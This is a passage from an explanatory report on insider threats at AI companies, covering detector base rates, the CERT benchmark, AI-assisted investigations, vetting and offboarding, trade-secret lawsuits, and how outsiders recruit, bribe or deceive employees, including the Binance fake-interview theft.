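When *b* is very small, precision depends mainly on *f*. Even if the detector in the example caught all 5 insiders, precision would rise only to 9%. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about attacks on computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to conclude that, because a detector clears 99% of innocent people, anyone it flags is 99% likely to be guilty.

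A company can reduce false alarms by watching fewer people. If it runs the detector only on the 100 people with the most sensitive access, it will wrongly flag about one person per run. Precision depends on how many of the harmful insiders are in that group.

| People watched | Harmful insiders among them | Correctly flagged, on average | Wrongly flagged, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
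| All 5,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| The 100 with the most sensitive access | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 83% |
| The same 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 48% |
| The same 100 | 0.1 (the company's average rate) | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |

If the 100 are no more likely to be a threat than other staff, each alert is as unreliable as before, but analysts have only one to check instead of 54. They can then check it properly, and it concerns someone in the group that could do the most damage. There is reason to expect a higher base rate in this group, because a thief who wants the weights needs access and a foreign service will target people who have it. But the company may also have vetted them more carefully, which would lower the rate. The other 4,900 staff would still need lighter monitoring, since many of them can open valuable documents.

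The 1% false-positive rate is also for a single run, and companies run these tools continuously. If the detector ran on each of 250 working days and its errors were independent, it would flag 92% of innocent staff at least once a year. In practice the errors are not independent, because the same person works late every week. Fewer people are therefore flagged, but some remain under suspicion more or less permanently.

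Triage applies a second test to the people flagged by the first. If the second test were as good as the first and independent of it, the 54 suspects would shrink to about 4 guilty people and, on average, 0.5 innocent people, so 89% of those still flagged would be guilty. Real tests make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. For example, someone who moves many files at night to meet a deadline may be flagged for both unusual hours and unusual downloads.

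Requiring two signals also misses people who produce only one. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated a company with three problem employees, including a developer whose only fault was leaving a password in shared code. The developer never reached the two-signal threshold that Flynt used to find the others, so Flynt used a separate scan for exposed passwords, where one instance justifies an alert.

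### What research on detectors shows

Companies rarely publish their employees' activity logs, so researchers test most detectors on Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset. This synthetic (computer-generated) dataset covers logons, files, emails, web use and connected devices at an imaginary organisation over about 17 months from January 2010. One version, r4.2, contains about 32.8 million activities by 1,000 employees, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities and attributed them to 70 employees. A larger version, r5.2, has 99 insiders among 2,000 employees.

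Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks found and is 1 for a perfect detector. In 2025, Song and colleagues scored 0.894 on a later version, r6.2, with a language model trained first on general behaviour and then on individual users. Flynt calls this the strongest result he knows of on that version. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report 0.955 for another detector on r6.2, but they drew their own test records, and scores from different samples are not really comparable.

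Yu and colleagues tested how much such scores depend on the dataset. They had AI agents play the staff of three 20-person organisations for a simulated month that included 15 kinds of insider attack. They then ran four existing detectors on the logs, a standard statistical classifier (SVM) and three neural networks.

| Detector | F1 on CERT | F1 on simulated technology company | F1 on simulated finance company | F1 on simulated medical institution |
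|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| CNN | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GCN | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DS-IID | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Every detector did worse on the new data. When Yu and colleagues trained the detectors on CERT and tested them on the new organisations, three of the four flagged every record as an attack. A company that bought a detector because of its CERT score could get similar results.

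Part of the trouble is that CERT looks artificial. Five security experts rated the realism of log entries from 1 to 5, and gave CERT an average of 1.78. Logs from a competition between student teams averaged 4.25, and the new simulated logs averaged 4.20. Much of CERT's text is meaningless strings of words. Its harmless behaviour follows fixed rules, so a detector can learn patterns that come from the program that generated the data. The simulation also predates workplace chat systems such as Slack, where much of an AI company's work takes place.

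The other part is the base rate. In r4.2, the version with 1,000 employees, 7% are insiders. The detector in the worked example, which catches 90% of harmful employees and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, would have a precision of 87% there, compared with 8% at the company where one person in a thousand is harmful. Test samples can be even less realistic. DS-IID's published scores on CERT imply that about a third of the test records were attacks and that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and one attack per thousand records, its precision would fall from 96% to about 5%.

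Researchers who keep the natural proportions have the opposite problem of too few malicious examples to learn from. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) trained on 146,721 normal activity sequences and 84 malicious ones. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) trained its detector on the innocent periods of employees labelled malicious in the dataset. This may help to isolate what changes when an attack begins, but companies don't know in advance which employees will become malicious, so they can't tell whose data to train on.

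Accuracy, the share of all records that a detector classifies correctly, is even more misleading. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave two language models 381 ordinary log entries and 4 planted threats. Both models found all four threats, but OpenAI's GPT-4o also wrongly flagged slightly more than 10% of the ordinary entries, or roughly ten false alarms for every real threat. Software that labeled every entry ordinary would have been 99% accurate while missing all four threats.

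False alarms per day are easier for a security team to interpret. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tested a set of rules on the 1,000-employee version of CERT and got about 80 false alarms a day. Requiring several kinds of evidence cut this to about 6, which would still mean about 30 a day at a company of 5,000. Another method in the same test raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost no insiders. The paper also wrongly describes CERT as real company data.

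Despite this, researchers still use CERT. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (August 2026) used r5.2 to test language models with no training on the task. The models turn raw logs into a list of warning signs, then judge how those signs develop over time. Every configuration beat an earlier system based on language models. This is good evidence that the method improves on its predecessor, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform at a real company.

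Real data exist for security alerts in general. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a Microsoft collection of 1.6 million alerts from about 6,100 organisations. An AI developer that staged thefts to test its controls could publish its detection rate and the share of alerts that turn out to be innocent. Those figures would help other companies, but they would also let thieves estimate their chances of getting away with it.

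### AI as the investigator

AI may help most after an alert has been raised, because a language model can read logs, messages and job descriptions together, as a human analyst does. Several companies say or reportedly believe that this works, though there is little public evidence in each case.

In a post about the Alfozan case, quoted by India TV News' *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US*, OpenAI wrote that it had "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from" and had identified an employee who planted it. The company did not describe what the models did, but they could plausibly have identified an unfamiliar circuit board or searched building and computer records.

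According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, the complaint relies largely on more conventional evidence, including camera footage and the second recorder in Alfozan's bag. It also cites questions about building and hiding a recorder, allegedly submitted from a chatbot account linked to his wife. Some of the questions contained the hardware's MAC address, which identifies a specific device. Pilton told Cybernews that people probably did the key work and that AI companies rarely miss a chance for marketing. He was commenting from outside the company, but OpenAI has published nothing showing that the models found something its staff would have missed.

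Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI was both the alleged victim and the holder of a private customer's conversations. Its investigators should have obtained them through the police, as any other employer would have to. Otherwise an AI company could read the private chats of anyone it suspected, and of their families.

TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* reports a second account, which two Exabeam executives gave at a 2026 conference. Exabeam is a security company that sells the kind of software it credits with catching the insider. In the summer of 2025 it hired a remote worker who, it says, was a North Korean using a stolen identity. When he first signed in, a threat-intelligence feed, which lists details associated with known attackers, linked his username to North Korean activity. Staff thought the feed might be mistaken,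 but they quietly isolated his laptop from the rest of the network.

Meanwhile, Exabeam's monitoring software was producing scattered alerts about him for actions such as downloading files from a malicious site and installing remote-access software. Exabeam's AI agent collected the alerts, analyzed them in light of his job and recent hiring, and reported a pattern that can precede a compromised insider. Kevin Kirkwood, the company's security chief, said the agent did in seconds what would have taken analysts three to four hours. His team then watched the man for five hours as he tried to take company data, disabled the laptop when he began deleting files, and sent the evidence to the FBI. The man had given Exabeam an Austin address, and about a week later, Kirkwood said, the team saw that the FBI had shut down a site in the Austin area that housed such workers' laptops.

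Even by Exabeam's account, the feed raised the first suspicion, not the AI agent, and staff had isolated the laptop because of it. A match with a list of known attackers also makes guilt far more likely than for a random employee, so the agent had an easier problem than the one in the worked example. If the agent saved as much time elsewhere, it would matter a good deal. At three to four hours each, checking 54 flagged people would take one analyst at least four weeks. An agent that did it in seconds would not change the base rate, but it would let the company check everyone properly.

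That depends on the agent judging correctly, which Flynt tested. He gave ten language models 51 days of logs from his simulated company, in which a malicious employee called Jax phoned a colleague, Chris, and tricked him into giving access to his account. The login that followed appeared in the logs under Chris's name. All ten models spotted the connection between the call and the login, but eight still classed Chris as a suspect. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because the login came from an unfamiliar device while Chris was working normally on his own device.

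The models also differed greatly in how many innocent people they flagged before any wrongdoing began. Most flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. One in 48 is about 2%, twice the rate in the worked example, and at a company of 5,000 that rate would mean flagging about 100 people. Newer models would probably do better, but real logs are harder to interpret than Flynt's, which contained explicit labels for unfamiliar devices and a field connecting the phone call to the login. A perfect score on the final verdicts meant identifying both guilty employees and accusing nobody else.

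OpenAI has also reportedly used AI to look for people who talk to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report in The Information that cites one person familiar with the matter. According to that report, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

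A list of people who could open a leaked document is a weak basis for accusation. If 40 people could open it and one of them leaked it, the other 39 are innocent. The leaker may also be someone who isn't on the list but heard about the document from a colleague. The search works the same way whether the person leaked a trade secret or a safety concern that managers had ignored. Because the search tool has access to everyone's messages, it needs at least the controls that apply to a human investigator, including a record of each search and approval from outside the security team.

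### What monitoring cannot see

An access log shows what people could have learned from a document, but not what they did with the information afterwards. An engineer who reads about a training method and later describes it to a friend at a rival company leaves the same log entries as one who reads about it and tells nobody. The log can help investigators narrow the search after a leak to people who opened the file, but before a leak it can at most show that someone is reading a lot of material unrelated to their job.

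Conversations leave even less of a record. A company could record its own meetings to find out who heard what, but that would create a collection of recordings and transcripts much like the one prosecutors say Alfozan made. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that he allegedly sorted his transcripts by date and renamed them to describe their contents.

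His case also shows how little an employer can see of personal devices. Investigators searched his own computer and phone, and the chatbot account was linked to his wife. The activity more likely to have been visible to OpenAI was ambiguous. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune, says investigators reported that he had opened a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs". An employee from Saudi Arabia might do that out of curiosity. A company could ban personal phones from its most sensitive rooms, but it can't inspect them in employees' homes.

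Colleagues sometimes notice behaviour that monitoring software cannot detect, such as a coworker photographing a screen or boasting about a start-up abroad. The Frontier Model Forum recommends training staff about insider threats for this reason, and DCSA requires contractors' cleared employees to report information that may indicate one. These reports also have a base-rate problem, since most odd behaviour at work is harmless. People may also be quicker to report a colleague who is foreign or unpopular. Analysts should look for an innocent explanation as carefully when a colleague files a report as when software raises an alert.

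## Vetting new staff and closing access when people leave

Monitoring only covers people who already have access. A company can also vet people before giving them access, and check what they have copied when they resign. In the known cases, checks at resignation would probably have caught more than checks at hiring.

### What an employer can check

Most technology companies check only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. The law also allows employers to compare an identity document with the person presenting it, and to ask universities and former managers to confirm a CV. California allows employers to use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. Debt can make a bribe harder to refuse, though most people in debt do not steal.

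An employer mostly has to rely on staff to declare their outside interests. It can ask them to list second jobs, shares in other companies and applications to foreign talent programmes. A dishonest employee will leave things out, but if the company discovers the omission, it has a reason to act without having to prove theft.

A check at hiring would probably have found nothing against Linwei Ding, whose first upload and job offer from Rongshu came three years after he joined Google. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Repeat checks would have given Google more chances to learn about Rongshu.

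A US government security clearance requires a much deeper investigation. Officials examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They take fingerprints and may require a polygraph. Lying to them can be a crime. They want to know, among other things, whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail the person.

A private company cannot get security clearances for its staff just by asking. A clearance is the government's decision that someone may see government secrets, and an agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application. To become a sponsor, a company needs a facility clearance, which the government gives to firms that must handle classified material. Google's chip designs and OpenAI's training methods are company secrets and generally not classified, so working on them does not qualify anyone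 for a clearance. Clearances are also normally open only to US citizens.

State law makes it hard for private employers to copy the process. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, Just Security, July 2026) explains that a California employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. But an applicant whom the investigator has mistaken for someone else may have no way to find out except by reading the report.

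### Applicants who use someone else's identity

A background check examines the record of the identity an applicant gives, so it will come back clean if the applicant has stolen the identity of a real American with a clean record. Gekker and colleagues report that North Korean operatives have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States this way, sometimes with AI-generated pictures. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps employers' laptops running so that the worker seems to be in the country. Exabeam discovered its suspected North Korean employee only after he had signed in.

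The most reliable defence is probably to meet new staff in person, check their documents and hand them their laptops. This is easy with researchers who will work in the office anyway, but much harder with remote contractors, such as the tens of thousands who have rated answers for Anthropic. A company may do better to assume that some contractors' identities are false and limit what each contractor can access.

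Identity checks help only against people who hide who they are. Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan both worked under their own names.

### Whether to employ foreign nationals

Alfozan's arrest strengthened an existing campaign against foreign staff at AI companies. Humans First, a group that wants democratic oversight of AI, warns that foreign nationals at these companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint. Its chair, Amy Kremer, argues that a spy does not need to steal a model, because knowing what a company is working on and with whom is valuable enough. Alfozan allegedly recorded this kind of information.

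Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that some Trump administration officials suggested going further by barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but it could impose the same one on another model.

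A lasting ban would affect a large part of the workforce. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied elsewhere, so the share of foreign nationals must be lower. They also cite a survey of authors at leading AI conferences, in which 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. They expect a ban to push these researchers towards competitors abroad, above all in China, which actively recruits them.

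Companies also face legal risk if they adopt a ban on their own. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most hiring discrimination based on citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination based on national origin, including against visa holders. Both laws make exceptions for some jobs with government security requirements.

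The Justice Department recently enforced the citizenship rule against OpenAI for allegedly favouring foreigners. Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* reports allegations that the company discouraged US workers from applying for certain jobs, fewer than ten in all, because it preferred temporary visa holders. For instance, it allegedly advertised the jobs on late-night radio. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but settled. If it now turned away refugees to look safer, it would risk breaking the same law.

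### Does nationality predict theft?

No published comparison of theft rates among AI staff by nationality seems to exist. The known criminal cases cannot show how the rates differ, because companies and the FBI look hardest at people with foreign ties. Gekker and colleagues describe the Ding case as theft for China's benefit, but the judge has since overturned his espionage convictions.

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from the first Trump administration, shows the risk of investigating people because of their background. According to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026), prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. The dropped cases do not show how many spies there were, but they do show that this approach can lead prosecutors to charge many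 people they cannot convict.

Nationality probably still makes some difference, because China and other states recruit among their own citizens and can threaten relatives back home. But the two big civil suits concern secrets that allegedly went to an American rival, and a US citizen could sell those just as easily.

Nationality would be a poor filter even if foreign nationals did pose a higher risk. Suppose that half the staff at the last section's example company, which has 5,000 staff and 5 harmful insiders, are foreign nationals, and that each is four times as likely to be harmful as a US citizen. Both assumptions are invented. On average, 4 of the 5 insiders would then be among the 2,500 foreign nationals, or 0.16% of that group. Dismissing the whole group would remove 2,496 harmless people along with the 4 harmful ones, and would leave the fifth insider in place.

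The ban that officials considered might also have missed Alfozan. He is a permanent resident, and US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

### Vetting by level of access

Khawam and Schnabel propose that companies investigate each person according to the harm their access could do. They borrow from firms that handle export-controlled technology. Showing that technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so these firms keep written plans for who may see what.

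| Access | Vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status and a check against government lists |
| People who query unreleased models or test models for cyber or weapons risks | Also a review of foreign travel, contacts and financial ties |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire, criteria taken from government clearances, and continuous vetting |

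The review of foreign ties follows a rule for weapons technology, under which certain companies may consider a person's "substantive contacts" with particular countries instead of nationality alone. These include regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals. Read literally, this would cover an engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday, so someone has to judge what each contact means. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the US agency that investigates people for security clearances, told C4ISRNET that automated tools can find patterns but that human analysts must assess context and intent.

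A review of foreign ties would presumably have raised questions about Alfozan's frequent trips to Saudi Arabia and his contacts there. But whether he would have been reviewed depends on his official access, which did not include the conference room. Vetting people according to their official access works less well against those who exceed it.

Some cases would still need a government licence. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but none covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay off the controlled work until officials decide. The policy for weapons-related technical data is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to exclude them from certain tests, such as those that try to draw weapons information out of a model. Companies would still be excluding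 people by nationality, but from a few tasks rather than from employment.

### Clearances or tailored checks

Gekker and colleagues write that the government could extend the clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles. It could also run tailored investigations that use parts of that process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The experts surveyed ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put them among the ten most important priorities.

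Clearances would give companies the most thorough investigation available, and cleared staff could see classified warnings about who is targeting them. But clearances would be slow and expensive to introduce. Companies would need facility clearances and specialist security officers, and Gekker and colleagues think Congress would have to clarify which firms the rules cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing clearance procedures are too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a crisis, which suggests the system has little spare capacity. The biggest difficulty is probably that clearances are usually limited to citizens, so a company that required them for work on its weights would exclude its foreign staff unless the government changed that rule.

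Tailored checks avoid this problem because they could cover anyone. A company cannot do them well alone, because the government holds the intelligence files. A June 2026 presidential memorandum listed help with vetting among the ways agencies may support AI companies. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules, but an employee could lose a job because of a file that neither the employee nor the employer has read. People who are refused a clearance can usually learn the reasons and appeal, and tailored checks would need a similar process.

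Tailored checks with a right of appeal seem better than security clearances for most AI companies, at least while so many of their researchers come from abroad. Clearances make more sense for the small groups that already work on classified projects.

### Checking what people take before they leave

Companies vary in how quickly they cut off a resigning employee's access. Apple let Tang Tan, a senior hardware executive, stay for several months after he gave notice in late 2023, according to *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026). In June 2026, the company quickly showed out its smart-glasses chief, who was leaving for OpenAI. A fast exit prevents an orderly handover and does nothing about files the person has already copied.

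Xuechen Li, one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, had access to all parts of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling shares in the company. He resigned on 28 July to join OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of its security logs.

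xAI had the evidence when Li resigned. If it had reviewed his recent transfers on 28 July, it would probably have found the copying while he was still an employee and before he signed anything. A review of every leaver's last few months takes some work, but it doesn't require the company to predict who will steal. Resignation also narrows the search to a small group at a time when taking files is unusually tempting. Extending the review back several months would not catch everyone. With Ding, it would have found the December 2023 upload but not those from 2022.

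xAI's contract also entitled it to inspect a departing employee's personal accounts to confirm that he had deleted company files. By its own account, it relied on Li's signature and let him go without further investigation. The certificate gave xAI another claim to bring in court but, like the statements Google obtained, did not protect the files.

According to xAI, Li admitted the theft at meetings in mid-August, with his lawyer present, and agreed to hand over his passwords. xAI says the list he provided lacked the password he had changed on 11 August, and that he then said he had forgotten it. An inspection agreement is therefore most useful before the person knows the company suspects something.

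### Making sure access has ended

A departing engineer may have accounts on dozens of systems, as well as shared passwords, digital keys and AI agents that use any of these. The company needs a list of them all, and after it closes the accounts, someone should try them to confirm that they no longer work.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, alleges two failures to close one engineer's access when he left. Gurman reports that Chang Liu joined OpenAI's hardware division without returning his Apple laptop, and that a software bug let him still reach Apple's internal file servers. Apple says he told a former colleague, Alyssa Peng, that he found this funny, and then downloaded designs and manufacturing details while working for OpenAI. Locking the laptop remotely, as Google did with Ding's, might have prevented some of this, depending on how he connected.

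Peng, who still worked at Apple, allegedly used her own laptop to help him get more. She joined OpenAI in April 2026. Closing a leaver's accounts doesn't stop friends who stay from helping them, so the company also has to tell remaining staff that a former colleague is now an outsider, even one they speak to every day.

Apple also alleges in the suit that Tan, now OpenAI's hardware chief, asked applicants to bring unreleased parts to interviews and drew up a checklist that helped recruits avoid notice by Apple's security staff. OpenAI denies wanting anyone's trade secrets and says that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. A hiring company can reduce the risk of receiving trade secrets by telling applicants in writing to bring nothing from their employer and by forbidding interviewers to ask about unreleased products.

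### Where the lawsuits stand

Early in the case against Li, on 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025). The order required Li to surrender his devices and accounts temporarily, and barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

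The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Li invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Lin let him do so question by question. A criminal investigation can therefore make it harder for a company to learn where its files went. Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting order for December 2025. There seem to be no public reports since then of a judgment in the suit or of criminal charges.

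xAI has so far lost its separate suit against OpenAI. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did and not what OpenAI did. The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that too, on 15 June, and did not allow another attempt. In her view, ruling for xAI could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* quotes her. xAI filed its opening brief in an appeal in August, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

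Li never started work at OpenAI, so xAI also had little basis for saying that OpenAI used his files. Even if he had started, it would have been difficult to prove that OpenAI used them. Beck Reed Riden describes an earlier case in which a court inferred copying partly because a self-driving-car start-up had made implausibly fast progress ten weeks after a rival's executive left. That inference is harder to draw about leading AI companies, because they release new capabilities constantly and outsiders can rarely tell whether a stolen method contributed to one. A company whose methods have reached a competitor may therefore never be able to prove it in court.

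Apple has done better at an early stage of its suit, which OpenAI asked the court to dismiss in August. On 13 October 2026 Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over copies of devices and material from job interviews, and authorised questioning of Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. He refused Apple early access to OpenAI's research on batteries and metal finishes, according to an Italian report, *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). The next day he said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction, The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices. Davila can enforce the promise, but he has not decided whether anyone stole trade secrets.

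Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an employee who moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it has policies against using former employers' confidential information. OpenAI has asked for time to investigate before deciding whether to bring claims of its own.

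## Manipulated and coerced employees

Outsiders may manipulate or coerce employees who have already passed vetting. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that before Anthropic's shares were listed in November, the company warned investors in its filing with the US financial regulator that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

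### How an outsider recruits an insider

A patient recruiter picks a person, finds a reason to meet them, asks for something small, and only later offers money or makes a threat. Few public cases show the whole sequence, and most of the good evidence comes from outside AI.

A useful target for a recruiter is an employee with valuable access and a weakness to exploit. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged a Russian man, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow and following the staff of a technology and defence company. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent* identifies the company as Palantir. FBI agents found ten handwritten addresses, at least five of them linked to employees' homes. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals Chilling Alleged Russian Spy Plot Targeting Palantir Staff*, his notebook also contained profiles of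 employees that listed their relatives, past jobs, and perceived strengths and weaknesses. A recruiter would want much the same information, but the press accounts of the charges do not mention any attempt to recruit someone, and D'iu is presumed innocent.

Recruiters can find people in financial trouble without following them. In 2025 Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, traced a network of sham consultancies and headhunters that aimed job advertisements at former US officials and AI researchers. He thought the network was exploiting the finances of officials who had just lost their jobs. Intelligence analysts said that people it hired might be asked for increasingly sensitive information, or for the names of others to approach. Realitatea's *Angajatii din domeniul tehnologiei, dati afara de Elon Musk, racolati*, which relays Reuters'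 investigation, reports that Reuters could not establish whether the firms had links to the Chinese government or had hired any former officials. The Chinese embassy said China knew nothing of the firms.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach to an employee rarely begins with a request for secrets. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports his examples of how one might begin, which are a conference, a business introduction, drinks or a dating app. O'Neill's warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep things secret. People explain these signs away because any of them could also describe a new friendship or romance.

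At this stage, a recruiter gets much of what they want through elicitation, drawing out confidential information in conversation that seems innocent. For example, a stranger at a conference might say something slightly wrong about how large models are trained and wait for a researcher to correct it. Each answer may be harmless alone, but someone who learns from one employee that a training run has ended, and from another which specialists the company is hiring, can start to guess at the company's plans. The employees and the company may never find out.

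The recruiter then asks for small favours. In 2017 a Chinese university invited an engineer from GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, to give a talk, and paid his travel costs and a fee of $3,500. There he met Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was using a false name. Xu later asked him for technical details of GE's work, but by then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. Paid talks are ordinary for researchers, so the first request can be one that any academic host might make.

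A favour also gives the recruiter leverage over the employee. An employee who has taken an undeclared fee has probably broken a company rule, and the person who paid it can threaten to reveal this. The threat is stronger if the company punishes small breaches harshly.

A recruiter can pay, blackmail or threaten an employee. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a US jury convicted in 2022, gave Saudi Arabia private information about users who criticised the kingdom. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars in return and that the gifts began with a luxury watch, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

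Some recruiters offer bribes without first befriending the employee. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents to copy customer records. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the agents' access did not expose passwords, private keys or funds. The criminals wanted the records to trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

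Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, although the theft affected less than 1% of its monthly users, which Fortune (2025) calculates as fewer than 80,000 people. Weiss and Roberts (2025) call it the biggest security incident in the company's history. The criminals probably spent far less on bribes than the theft cost Coinbase. The case suggests that companies should compare each person's access with their pay. A contractor who rates a model's answers is much cheaper to bribe than a senior AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares, and the company may never have met the contractor.

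### The employee who doesn't know

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, without needing any employee to agree to help. Binance traced part of the break-in to a job application by one of its software engineers.

In September someone posing as a project director contacted the engineer through a genuine job site, where his profile mentioned Binance. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes a first interview with a supposed human resources representative and a second with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The first interviewer shared a social media account with personal photographs and videos to win his trust, according to Business Today's *From dream job pitch to $6.3 bn heist*. The engineer then downloaded code onto his work computer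 for a skills test. The code contained malware that Binance's security tools did not recognise, and the attackers moved from his computer to those of colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets.

The attackers already knew who those colleagues were. In June another engineer had installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of others on the wallet team. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group and that North Korea rejects the accusation.

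A sham job interview works well partly because the victim has a reason to hide it. Few people looking for a new job will ask their current employer's security team whether a recruiter is genuine. A company could pay an outside service to check recruiters for its staff without telling managers who asked. It could also tell staff never to run a recruiter's test on a work computer, and that it will not punish anyone for having an interview.

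The engineer would presumably have stopped at once if he had understood what was happening. That is the main practical difference between a deceived employee and a coerced one. Warnings, checks on strangers and safer computers all help deceived employees. Coerced employees already understand their situation, so another training course adds nothing, and they need a way out that seems safer than obeying.

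Many of these employees are probably manipulated first and coerced later. A researcher who takes on weekend consulting for a pleasant client may realise after six months who the client is. By then they have done something wrong without meaning to, and they can either tell their employer or hope that the next request is the last. Their choice will depend a good deal on how they expect the employer to respond.

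### The Northern Bank robbery

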